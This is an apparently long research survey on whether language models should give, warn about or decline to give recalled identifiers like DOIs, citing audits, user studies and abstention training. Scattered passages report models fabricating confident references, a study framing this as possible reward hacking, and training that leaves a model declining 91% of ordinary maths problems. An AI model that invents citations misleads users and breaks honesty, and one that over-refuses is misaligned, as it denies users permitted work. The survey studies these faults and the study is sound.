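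| Chance of being right | Decline | Plain answer | Warned answer, users check | Warned answer, users ignore the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −4.0 | −0.10 | −4.10 |
| 80% | 0 | −1.0 | 0.44 | −1.16 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

In practice, only some users will check the identifier. If half do, a wrong identifier given with a warning loses 5 points on average, and warning is the best choice only when the chance that the identifier is correct is between about 86% and 95%.

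The range also shrinks if the assistant can decline helpfully. If naming the right register and the title to search for is worth half a point, an identifier given with a warning must be at least 83% likely to be right to be the better reply, even if every user checks it. The case for warnings is therefore strongest when the assistant can offer little other help and its users are careful.

### How people respond to warnings

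Experiments differ on how much warnings change people's behaviour. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest effects. It tested phrases that a model might put before the answer to a trivia question, and people could either rely on the answer or look it up themselves. They relied on it 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and only 4% when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The rates are all multiples of 4%, so each probably comes from about 25 responses, but the gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to be chance.

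In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in a much larger experiment. In June 2025 they showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about house plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. Some participants saw no indicator of reliability or only icons for sources. The rest saw high or low confidence shown by a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the reply itself.

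Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers marked high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low-confidence averaged 3.62, so even people who had just seen a warning leaned towards believing the answer. Warren and colleagues found no sign that any one format worked better than the others.

Zhou and colleagues asked people to choose between using an answer and looking it up, whereas Warren and colleagues asked for an opinion on a screenshot. The replies in the screenshots were full and plausible, so participants could judge them by their content. Readers can't judge a bare DOI that way, so they may pay more attention to the words around it. If so, Zhou and colleagues' trivia experiment is the better guide to identifiers, but neither experiment included any.

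Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people detect AI errors and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial they cover, medical students used ChatGPT to make diagnoses, and the standard warning that it can make mistakes didn't change how they responded to its advice. Information about where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in a 2023 study it helped people spot errors in three kinds of task. A warning that models often get DOIs wrong would be information of this kind, but Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared warnings across types of content.

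*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports a small survey in which 52 people gave 378 ratings after reading short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Moving the disclaimer or printing it in bold made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. But people rated this influence at an average of 3.12 out of 5 even for texts with no disclaimer, so the ratings can't have measured it well. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one reported more confidence in the AI because of it.

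A warning should ideally make people reject wrong answers and keep right ones. In a 2025 experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues, Bo and colleagues gave 400 people AI advice on logic puzzles and numerical estimates. Adding a disclaimer and highlighting uncertain words each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. When Steyvers and colleagues (2025) matched the confidence of a model's wording to its actual confidence, people did get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a warning may work better when it reflects real differences in reliability.

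Being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones matters less with DOIs than with logic puzzles. Someone who distrusts a DOI can open it and check that the title matches, whereas someone who distrusts a puzzle answer still has to solve the puzzle. General suspicion is therefore enough for DOIs if it leads people to check. Suspicion doesn't help with a private person's birthday, which no public register can confirm.

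Some evidence suggests that people do check, though not consistently. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, and only 14 said they always did. About 52% said one reason they checked was to be accurate before sharing information, and 39% cited high stakes. These answers partly support the idea that users adjust their checking to their purpose. But people may overstate how often they check, and many who use AI for serious purposes apparently don't check its answers.

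Numerical confidence is also a problem because people interpret it differently. In eight interviews, Warren and colleagues heard several interpretations of a percentage, including the chance that the answer was right and the share of it that was accurate. The second makes no sense for a DOI, since a DOI that is 85% accurate doesn't work. One participant saw no need to check a very confident AI's answer, assuming the AI had already checked it. Writing "85% sure" beside a recalled DOI would discourage that reader from checking it, although the warning is meant to prompt a check.

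### Warnings on every answer

A warning that appears with every identifier can't help the reader choose which ones to check. In the earlier example of 100 requests for DOIs, half are for famous papers, whose DOIs the model nearly always gets right, and half are for obscure ones, whose DOIs it nearly always gets wrong. If the assistant gives the same warning with every answer, half of the DOIs are right, and the reader would have to check all 100 to find the errors. If it warns only about the obscure papers, 49 of the 50 unmarked DOIs are right, and only one of the 50 marked DOIs is. But an assistant that can separate the two groups this well should decline to answer for the obscure papers, because a DOI that is wrong 49 times out of 50 is little use as a lead.

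Selective warnings are most useful for identifiers that the assistant is only fairly likely to get right, such as those with a 70% or 80% chance of being correct. The assistant has to recognize which identifiers those are, which takes the same self-knowledge as a confidence threshold. Selective warnings also carry a risk that routine warnings don't, because readers may take the absence of a warning as a guarantee and be less likely to check an unmarked identifier that is wrong.

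Marking identifiers by where they came from avoids much of this difficulty. In a reply with both looked-up and recalled DOIs, software can reliably tell them apart and mark only the recalled ones. The mark shows which DOIs nobody has checked, though not how likely they are to be right. If the assistant has no tools, however, every identifier the user hasn't supplied comes from memory, so the mark becomes routine again.

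Developers may also favour routine notices because they take almost no effort to add and seem to move responsibility to the user. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that such notices offer much legal protection. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, so the case doesn't settle how a tribunal would treat a clear warning beside a particular identifier.

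### Warnings lost in copying

A warning protects only the people who see it, and someone who copies just the DOI into a reference list leaves the warning behind.

Copying the whole passage isn't much safer. In a study that Blanchard and colleagues summarise, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted plausible errors into a language model's replies and recorded 77 people using it for quizzes, summaries and travel plans. The people who relied on it too much often pasted entire paragraphs and skipped the step of understanding the task. People who work this way would copy the warning along with the DOI, but they might not read it. An author who left "unverified, please check" in a manuscript could even face a ban from arXiv, because Dietterich gives leftover remarks from a language model as an example of evidence for a ban. The warning would at least alert a moderator to the reference.

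Some formats have no good place for a warning. BibTeX ignores text outside an entry, so a warning there never reaches the bibliography. An entry can have a note field, but the standard styles print its contents in the finished paper. JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, doesn't allow comments. A developer can add a field that records whether each DOI came from memory or from Crossref, but this helps only if the receiving program acts on it.

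In these formats, a partial answer works better than a warning in words. A BibTeX entry is valid without a DOI, and the models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested sometimes left it out. A program or a person can see that the DOI is missing and look it up, and nobody can copy a wrong one. In JSON, the model can leave the DOI out only if the developer has allowed the field to be empty. If the developer requires a string in DOI format, the model has to supply one even when it is guessing.

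## How often recalled identifiers are right, and whether models can tell

The more often a model recalls identifiers correctly, the more correct answers users lose when it declines to give them. A confidence threshold or a selective warning requires the model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers have measured recall many times, mostly by asking models for scholarly references. They have less evidence on whether models can recognise their own errors, and most of it concerns titles rather than identifiers.

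### Naser's audit of ten models

One of the largest tests is *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026). M.Z. Naser, an engineer at Clemson University, asked ten models without search tools to list papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models gave 69,557 references. Software searched for each one in three databases of scholarly works (Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and scored the best match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser treated a reference as real if it scored at least 80, then repeated the analysis with a cut-off of 65.

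| Model | References given | No match at 80 | No match at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
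| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Across all ten models, 41.7% of references have no match at the strict cut-off and 17.4% have none at the looser one. The looser figure is the better estimate of the share of works that don't exist. Naser had another model search the web for a sample of the references, and it found 71 of the 75 that scored between 65 and 79. It also found 8 of the 75 that scored lower, so even the looser figure includes some real works.

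Most of the errors are distortions of real works. Of the references that failed the strict test, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. Another 31%, which Naser describes as corrupted versions of real titles, scored between 50 and 64. Only 6.0% resembled nothing in the databases. Distortion damages an identifier more than it damages a title.

Naser didn't ask for DOIs, so these figures show how often the cited works exist, not how often a DOI would be exact. DOI accuracy could be no higher than these figures, because a model can't give the right DOI for a work that doesn't exist. The table may also overstate recall from memory, because some prompts included a list of candidate papers to choose from and the totals appear to include those answers.

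Every model did worse when asked for recent advances than when asked for the most influential papers. Only the direction of this result is usable, because the published error rates for both kinds of request are higher than the overall rate. Results also varied by subject, with no match at the strict cut-off for 26.6% of references on AI and 50.1% of those on structural engineering, whose journals are less often free to read online.

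Newer models weren't always better. The strict rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the two families where Naser could compare sizes, the larger model made fewer errors.

Naser also asked the models to explain the same topics and told them not to cite anything. None of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation. He concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrication, but this result shows only that the models followed the instruction. They might still volunteer references when they aren't told not to.

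### Tests of the identifier itself

Naser left out the largest models, such as Claude Opus. Maxim Topaz and colleagues, who also ran the *Lancet* audit, included several of them in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models for the missing reference, along with a DOI or a PubMed identifier (the number PubMed gives each article). They counted an answer as verifiable if its title matched a real work and at least one of its identifiers led to that work.

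Of the 24,518 answers, 30.9% were verifiable. Another 12.0% named a real work but gave no identifier that led to it. When the models named a real work, they supplied a correct identifier 72% of the time. If only PubMed identifiers counted, the verifiable share fell to 18.0%. PubMed assigns its numbers in sequence, so nothing about an article predicts its number, but the share may also be lower because some answers included only a DOI.

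The best models did much better than the average. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a verifiable reference in 77.6% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76.6% and GPT-5.5 in 75.8%. These rates are still too low for a court filing. Some of the errors were real identifiers that belonged to other papers. For example, one model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed identifier of an orthodontics paper.

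A correct identifier didn't guarantee that the rest of the reference was right. Claude Opus 4.6 listed the authors correctly in 78.7% of its verifiable references and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7%. When a list was wrong, the model had usually named the first author correctly and invented the others. Software can easily fix such errors by using the identifier to fetch the full record.

The task was harder than giving the DOI of a named article, because the models first had to work out which article would fit. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the researchers removed was fabricated, so the models had no original to recall.

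Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIScholarBench*, tested the simpler request by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.3 the titles of 10,865 geographic information science articles published between 2020 and 2025 and asking for the DOIs. ChatGPT was the most accurate, with 87% right when also given the abstract and keywords, and 61% when given only the title and the name of the field. But Li and colleagues used the public web apps, which may search the web, so these rates probably overstate what the models can recall, especially as an abstract contains no clue to the digits in a DOI.

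Li and colleagues also reversed the task, asking models for the title that belongs to a DOI. Claude's accuracy fell from 48% to 28% when they added the abstract and told it to check that the title fitted. The models often wrote a title that suited the abstract but wasn't the real one. Telling a model to verify its answer can make a wrong answer more plausible if the model has nothing to verify it against.

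Smaller and older models do worse. For *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* (2025), researchers at Keimyung University in South Korea asked four such models for research on how people seek and use information in ten countries. They checked the DOIs in the 3,451 resulting citations against Crossref. More than half failed even for high-income countries, and more than 80% failed for India and Bangladesh. Failures were most common for works from the 2020s. The researchers counted any DOI found in Crossref as valid, even if it belonged to a different article, and would have counted a genuine DOI from another agency, such as DataCite, as invalid.

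The default version of ChatGPT-5 fabricated few references but made many smaller errors. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which used guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons, the model fabricated 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%). Fewer than half of the 2,736 were correct in all seven fields checked, including the PubMed identifier.

Studies disagree on whether DOIs are the hardest part of a reference. According to a review of earlier work by Rao and Callison-Burch, models get the title right most often and the DOI least often. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, found that author lists were the hardest. They collected about 108,000 references from nine open models on 50 computer science topics. When asked for 15 references at a time, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, got 53.5% of DOIs, 40.2% of titles and 13.1% of author lists right.

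It would be odd for a model to know more DOIs than titles. Qwen probably scored higher on DOIs because Chen and colleagues looked up each reference by its DOI first. If Qwen attached a real DOI to the wrong article, the lookup would succeed, and the DOI could count as correct while the title counted as wrong. The other eight models got between 6.4% and 29.8% of DOIs right in the same test, and these figures may also include real DOIs attached to the wrong articles.

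Models often get dates wrong, though dates have received less attention. Thelwall (2026), in *Do large language models know basic facts about journal articles?*, gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021. It usually gave the wrong publication year and rarely identified the journal. Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1-mini fill in biographical records of philosophers. For Kuno Fischer, born on 23 July 1824, it gave 22 April 1824. The year is right but the day and month are wrong, as expected if a model has learned roughly when someone lived but not their birthday.

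Netcraft's test of login pages is still the best evidence on how well models recall web addresses. In that test, about a third of the domains the models named were not ones the brands controlled. Researchers have tested recall of statute numbers and email addresses much less.

### Fame, recency and strict demands

A work's fame is a fairly good guide to whether a model will remember it. For *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen references were fully correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Among the real papers, citation count explained 56% of the variation in how closely the reference matched the true record. Accuracy began to rise at around 90 citations, and above about 1,250 the model reproduced many records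 almost word for word.

These thresholds come from a small sample. Niimi also measured closeness with software that compares meaning, so one reference scored 0.8 out of 1 despite invented co-authors and a false journal, volume and page range. The thresholds therefore don't show how famous a paper must be before a model knows its DOI.

Niimi found that the accuracy of titles and first authors improved early as citations increased, while that of co-authors and journals improved only at around 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for highly cited papers, and the accuracy of the year didn't depend on citations. Niimi suggests that people often mention a paper's title and first author but seldom write its page numbers outside reference lists. DOIs also seldom appear elsewhere, so a model may describe a famous paper accurately but get its DOI wrong.

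Fame can also cause errors. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published two heavily cited papers, "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 merged them into a nonexistent 2023 article titled "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". So rarity and poor storage, the two explanations that Kalai and colleagues left open, both seem to contribute.

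Models have difficulty citing recent works because few texts in their training data mention them. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models for references to support answers to 144 questions. When the researchers required works from a particular range of years, typically the last five, the share of references they could confirm fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. Nearly all the references carried a year in the required range, but the models invented works to fit it.

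Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic documents, and checked the references against Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Here too, stricter citation requirements went with more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims. An average of nine documents per system is too few to establish the size of the effect, but the study gives developers another reason not to make a DOI compulsory in a model's output.

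When Zhao, Tang and Qian asked for a survey of related work with eight references instead of five, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that could be confirmed rose to 47.5%. This may be because surveys tend to cover well-known works, which a model remembers best. The three other models did no better or got worse. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they asked for more references at once, and that the first two in a list were the most reliable.

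### Asking the model again

If a model is guessing, it may guess differently next time. Researchers can therefore repeat a question and compare the answers, which they call a consistency check. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, introduced a version for references. They had each of several models suggest 1,000 titles on computer science, and a web search for each exact title showed which ones existed. GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles. They then tested whether the same model could identify the inventions without any outside source:

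1. Ask the model who wrote the work with this title.
2. Ask again in two new conversations, so that the model can't copy its earlier answer.
3. Have the model estimate how much each pair of author lists overlaps, from 0% to 100%.
4. Average the estimates, and treat the title as invented if the average is below a chosen cut-off.

For example, a model suggested a paper titled "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". In one conversation it named Mark Braverman and three others as the authors, and in another it named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai. The two lists share no names, so the title is probably invented.

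Agrawal and colleagues measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 reached 0.878, but the check worked poorly with the smallest models.

The method suits DOIs well. The software can ask for the DOI itself several times and compare the strings character by character, without needing a model to judge the overlap. Suppose the model knows a share *s* of the DOIs and always gets those right, while its guesses at the others are always wrong. If two guesses at the same DOI match with probability *c*, then

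$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{two answers agree}) = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,c}$$

If the model knows half the DOIs and has to guess five random digits in the others, *c*, the chance that two guesses match, is one in 100,000, and two matching answers are almost certainly right. Matching answers are less reliable for birthdays. If the model knows half the birthdays and guesses evenly among 365 days for the rest, matching answers are right 99.7% of the time. If it guesses 1 January half the time, *c* is at least a quarter, and the figure falls to 80% or less. If it makes the same wrong guess every time, *c* is 1, and matching answers are no more likely to be right than a single answer.

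Repeating a question works best as a check when the model guesses differently each time. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different answers about Adam Kalai's birthday, and any two of them would have exposed the guess. The check also works fairly well for references. In Naser's audit, references that a model gave in at least two of three runs were real 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared in only one run.

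Agreement between different models was a slightly stronger sign that a title was real. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% were real, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. But models don't always err independently. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had far more titles in common than most other pairs, perhaps because OpenAI trained them on similar data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence. These figures also cover only whether a work exists, and models that agree on a paper could still give different DOIs for it.

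Naser also trained a classifier to recognise invented references from their text alone, and it reached an AUC of 0.834 on references from models it wasn't trained on. Invented references tended to list fewer authors and seldom included "et al.", but a bare DOI has no comparable clues.

### When wrong answers repeat

A consistency check fails when a model is likely to give the same wrong answer every time. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. Asked three times who wrote it, GPT-4 named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman each time, because they wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*, so the invented title passed the check. The same could happen with a DOI if a model always gives the DOI of a more famous article with a similar title.

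Many of the invented package names that Spracklen and colleagues collected were stable in this way. Common mistakes and outdated identifiers, such as the old section number of the Voting Rights Act, are likely to be stable too, and models trained on the same texts would tend to produce the same ones.

Invented references in published papers could eventually cause the same problem if models learn them. There is little sign of this so far. Topaz and colleagues removed published fabricated references from passages and gave the passages to the 26 models. The models almost never reproduced the missing reference and usually invented a different one.

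The result also depends on how the software chooses each token. Agrawal and colleagues sampled tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. Many developers instead have the software always take the most probable token. Repeating a question then gives nearly the same answer, so the check can't detect the model's uncertainty.

The check can also reject right answers. A model may recognise a real title but not remember who wrote it, and 28.6% of the references that appeared only once in Naser's test were real. Asking three times also triples the computation. Agrawal and colleagues called their own method "impractically expensive" and noted that consulting a publication index would be more accurate. For DOIs, a consistency check is therefore mainly useful to an assistant that can't reach a register. It could be more useful for identifiers that have no public register, such as email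 addresses, but wrong guesses will agree with each other when addresses follow an employer's naming pattern.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking the model once whether it is sure would take less computation. Agrawal and colleagues tested a similar question, asking ten times whether a paper with a given title existed and using the share of "yes" answers as the score. The simplest wording gave an AUC of 0.887 for GPT-4, about the same as asking for the authors. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking for the authors worked better. Combining the methods gave the best results for every model.

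Asking a model directly whether a work exists tends to fail for plausible titles, such as that of a survey of a well-known subject. The model can answer "yes" because such a work ought to exist. DOIs may be especially prone to this error, since a guessed DOI with the right prefix looks as plausible as a real one.

Models also seem to make little use of their ability to estimate their own reliability unless someone asks. Naser told every model to cite only papers it was confident existed, and Niimi told GPT-4.1 to leave a field empty if it was unsure, but both still received many errors. Naser's instruction may have been hard to follow, because the same prompt demanded at least eight papers. The two GPT-5 models gave less than half as many references as most of the others, and Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained them to cite only when their confidence is high. In the web apps that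 Li and colleagues tested, none of the three models gave any useful sign of uncertainty when it got a DOI wrong.

Claude Opus 4.8 is the main exception. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, it declined 52.1% of requests, saying it couldn't supply reliable details, while 24 of the other 25 models declined fewer than 3%. It fabricated 10.2% of all its responses, the lowest rate of any model, partly because it answered less often. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever declined, fabricated 13.0%.

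If Opus 4.8 had declined mainly when it would have been wrong, its remaining answers should have been unusually accurate, but they weren't. This inference is limited because it relies on comparing two different models, and nobody knows what Opus 4.8 would have written when it declined. Still, a high rate of abstention is not evidence that a model abstains when it would otherwise be wrong.

A percentage such as "80% sure" would be more useful for a threshold if answers with that rating were right about 80% of the time. Li and colleagues cite Xiong and colleagues, who found that asking models to express their uncertainty doesn't reliably improve calibration on questions that depend on knowledge. None of the studies of references described here tested whether models' percentages are accurate for DOIs.

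### Signals inside the model

A developer with access to a model's inner workings can look there for signs of guessing instead of relying on what the model writes about itself. The simplest signal is the probability the model gives each token. If it gives each of the last five digits of a DOI a probability of about one in ten, it is almost certainly guessing, because a DOI has only one correct form. A low probability is less informative for a title, since it may only mean that several wordings would do. Like a consistency check, this signal can miss a common mistake, because the model may give that mistake a high probability.

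Chen and colleagues fed finished references back into Qwen2.5-32B and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for each field of the reference. They then trained a separate probe, a simple classifier that uses those activations, to tell right from wrong in each field. On topics the probes hadn't seen in training, the AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 depending on the field, and was about 0.88 for DOIs.

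This is a strong result, but when Chen and colleagues tested each probe on the other four fields, the AUC was between 0.46 and 0.59, which is close to chance. A developer couldn't train a probe on titles and use it to screen DOIs, and would probably need separate labelled examples for statute numbers and email addresses. Chen and colleagues tested only computer science references and ran most of the analysis on one model.

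It is also unclear whether the DOI probe detects that a DOI is right for the work or only that it exists. If some of the DOIs counted as correct belonged to other articles, the probe may have learned only to recognise real DOIs. It would then detect invented DOIs but miss real ones given for the wrong work.

Chen and colleagues also tried to prevent errors by changing the network. They identified 30 neurons, out of about 1.77 million, whose activity was correlated with wrong DOIs. Making those neurons four times as active reduced DOI accuracy from 54.6% to 38.1%, so these neurons influence errors. Switching them off raised accuracy only to 55.2%, a difference of less than one reference in a test of about 100. This is unsurprising, because switching off neurons can't supply digits the model never learned.

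*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) reports features in Google's Gemma 2 models that show whether the model recognises a name. Features are patterns of activity that people can interpret. Some of these respond to familiar athletes, films, cities and songs, and others respond to unfamiliar ones. Artificially activating a feature for familiar names made the model more likely to invent facts about someone it didn't know, while activating one for unfamiliar names made it more likely to decline questions about someone it did know.

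*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact the user wants. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that other people wrote.

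An assistant can recognise an article without having learned its DOI. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) includes a small test of whether a model that recognises a paper also remembers an exact detail from it. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it recalled each of 180 papers and what size of effect each had reported, on a standard scale called Cohen's *d*. It reported recalling 14 of the papers, but none of the values it recalled was within 0.2 of the published one.

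## How models are trained to answer, look up or decline

A model that recognises an article without knowing its DOI should look the DOI up or decline to give one, and developers can try to teach it this after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model questions with suitable replies, and it learns to imitate the replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use both methods to make models helpful, but a model that learns to answer helpfully may also learn to make up references.

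Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, followed this change in three series of open models, comparing one version of each from before this training with three from successive stages of it. On questions about obscure but real works, the estimated share of replies with at least one false citation rose from 4.8% in the pretrained versions to 56.7% in the finished ones. Most of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning. The pretrained versions had a lower rate because they rarely cited anything, not because they knew the literature better. OLMo 2, for example, gave a citation in 5.3% of its replies before this training and 76.3% after it. Naboulsi didn't vary the rewards used in training, so the study can't show that they caused the fabrication. The finished models may simply have been following instructions.

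### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

A developer might try to improve a model's recall by fine-tuning it on thousands of titles with their DOIs. Every DOI would be correct, but the model would be practising writing digits it had mostly never learned.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a general form of this worry in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S short questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They collected 170 of the model's answers to each question and classed a fact as unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

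The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it did so it got worse at other questions. A simple equation fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Accuracy is a percentage, and *k* and *u* are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model had learned to reproduce. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. After long training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly recalled only 55.8% of the facts it had reliably known before. Accuracy also fell on types of question that weren't in the training set.

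Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm, but removing unknown facts from a set of DOIs would leave few examples. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also reports that a model becomes more likely to produce newly learned answers even in unrelated contexts. If the same happens with DOIs, fine-tuning could increase substitution by leading the model to attach newly learned DOIs to other articles.

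Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the unknown questions but changing their answers to "I don't know". When half of the facts in the training set were unknown, this changed the results per 100 test questions as follows.

| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36 | 22 | 41 |

The model gave about seven fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones. That is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a right one, which is surely true of most identifiers.

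### Supervised abstention

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had already turned this idea into a general method:

1. Ask the model a set of questions with known answers.
2. Compare its answers with the correct ones.
3. Add "I am sure" to the training examples it got right and "I am unsure" to those it got wrong.
4. Fine-tune the model on all of them.

The finished model gives an answer and then labels it sure or unsure, so software can withhold the unsure answers. In the main version, the training examples labeled "unsure" still contain the correct answer, so the model trains on facts it hasn't already learned. Another version replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty, which looks safer for DOIs given what Gekhman and colleagues found.

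A single attempt is a rough test of knowledge, since a model can guess right or make a mistake on something it knows. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking each question ten times and labelling the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. This method usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than the single attempt did. It builds the consistency check into training, so the assistant doesn't have to repeat every question in use.

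Later work has used many more samples. For a comparison in *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues labelled a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. This works less well for identifiers that are easy to guess. A model that picks birthdays uniformly at random has about a 50% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries, so about half of the birthdays it doesn't know would count as known. If it has to guess five random digits of a DOI, the chance is about 0.3%. A developer should therefore require several right answers before counting a birthday as known, but one is enough for a DOI.

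R-Tuning made models much more likely to decline questions with no valid answer, such as questions about invented concepts. On three sets of these questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model refused 96% to 98% after R-Tuning, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. But a model that refuses too many questions in general can also score high on this test.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with their version of R-Tuning on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and then gave it school mathematics problems. The model declined 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%, although the original model had solved 83.0%. The training had evidently taught it to decline in general rather than to recognise what it didn't know.

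### Rewards with three outcomes

Reinforcement learning scores the model's current answers, so it doesn't depend on a list of facts the model doesn't know, which would go out of date as the model changes. TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. The model writes several replies to the same question, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely.

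Suppose the model writes two replies to the same question, an abstention and a wrong answer. If every reply that isn't right earns −1, the two score the same and the model learns nothing from comparing them. If an abstention instead scores between a wrong answer and a right one, training makes abstaining more likely when the other reply is wrong and less likely when it is right.

Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG. The results without retrieved documents are the closest to recall from memory.

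| Model | Training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 40.1% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right or wrong only | 42.8% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three outcomes | 38.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 30.6% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Right or wrong only | 35.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Three outcomes | 24.9% | 8.7% |

Training with only two outcomes almost eliminated abstention, while training with three greatly reduced wrong answers. Training with three also reduced right answers, slightly for Llama and more for Qwen.

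These rewards also set a particular confidence threshold. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

If training penalizes a wrong identifier as much as it rewards a right one, and abstaining scores 0, the expected reward for answering is above 0 whenever *p*, the probability of being right, is above 50%. If a wrong identifier does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be 90%.

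| Chance of being right | Average reward in training | Average value if errors cost 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −5.0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The training therefore encourages the model to give every identifier it has a 50% to 90% chance of getting right, even though it should withhold them all.

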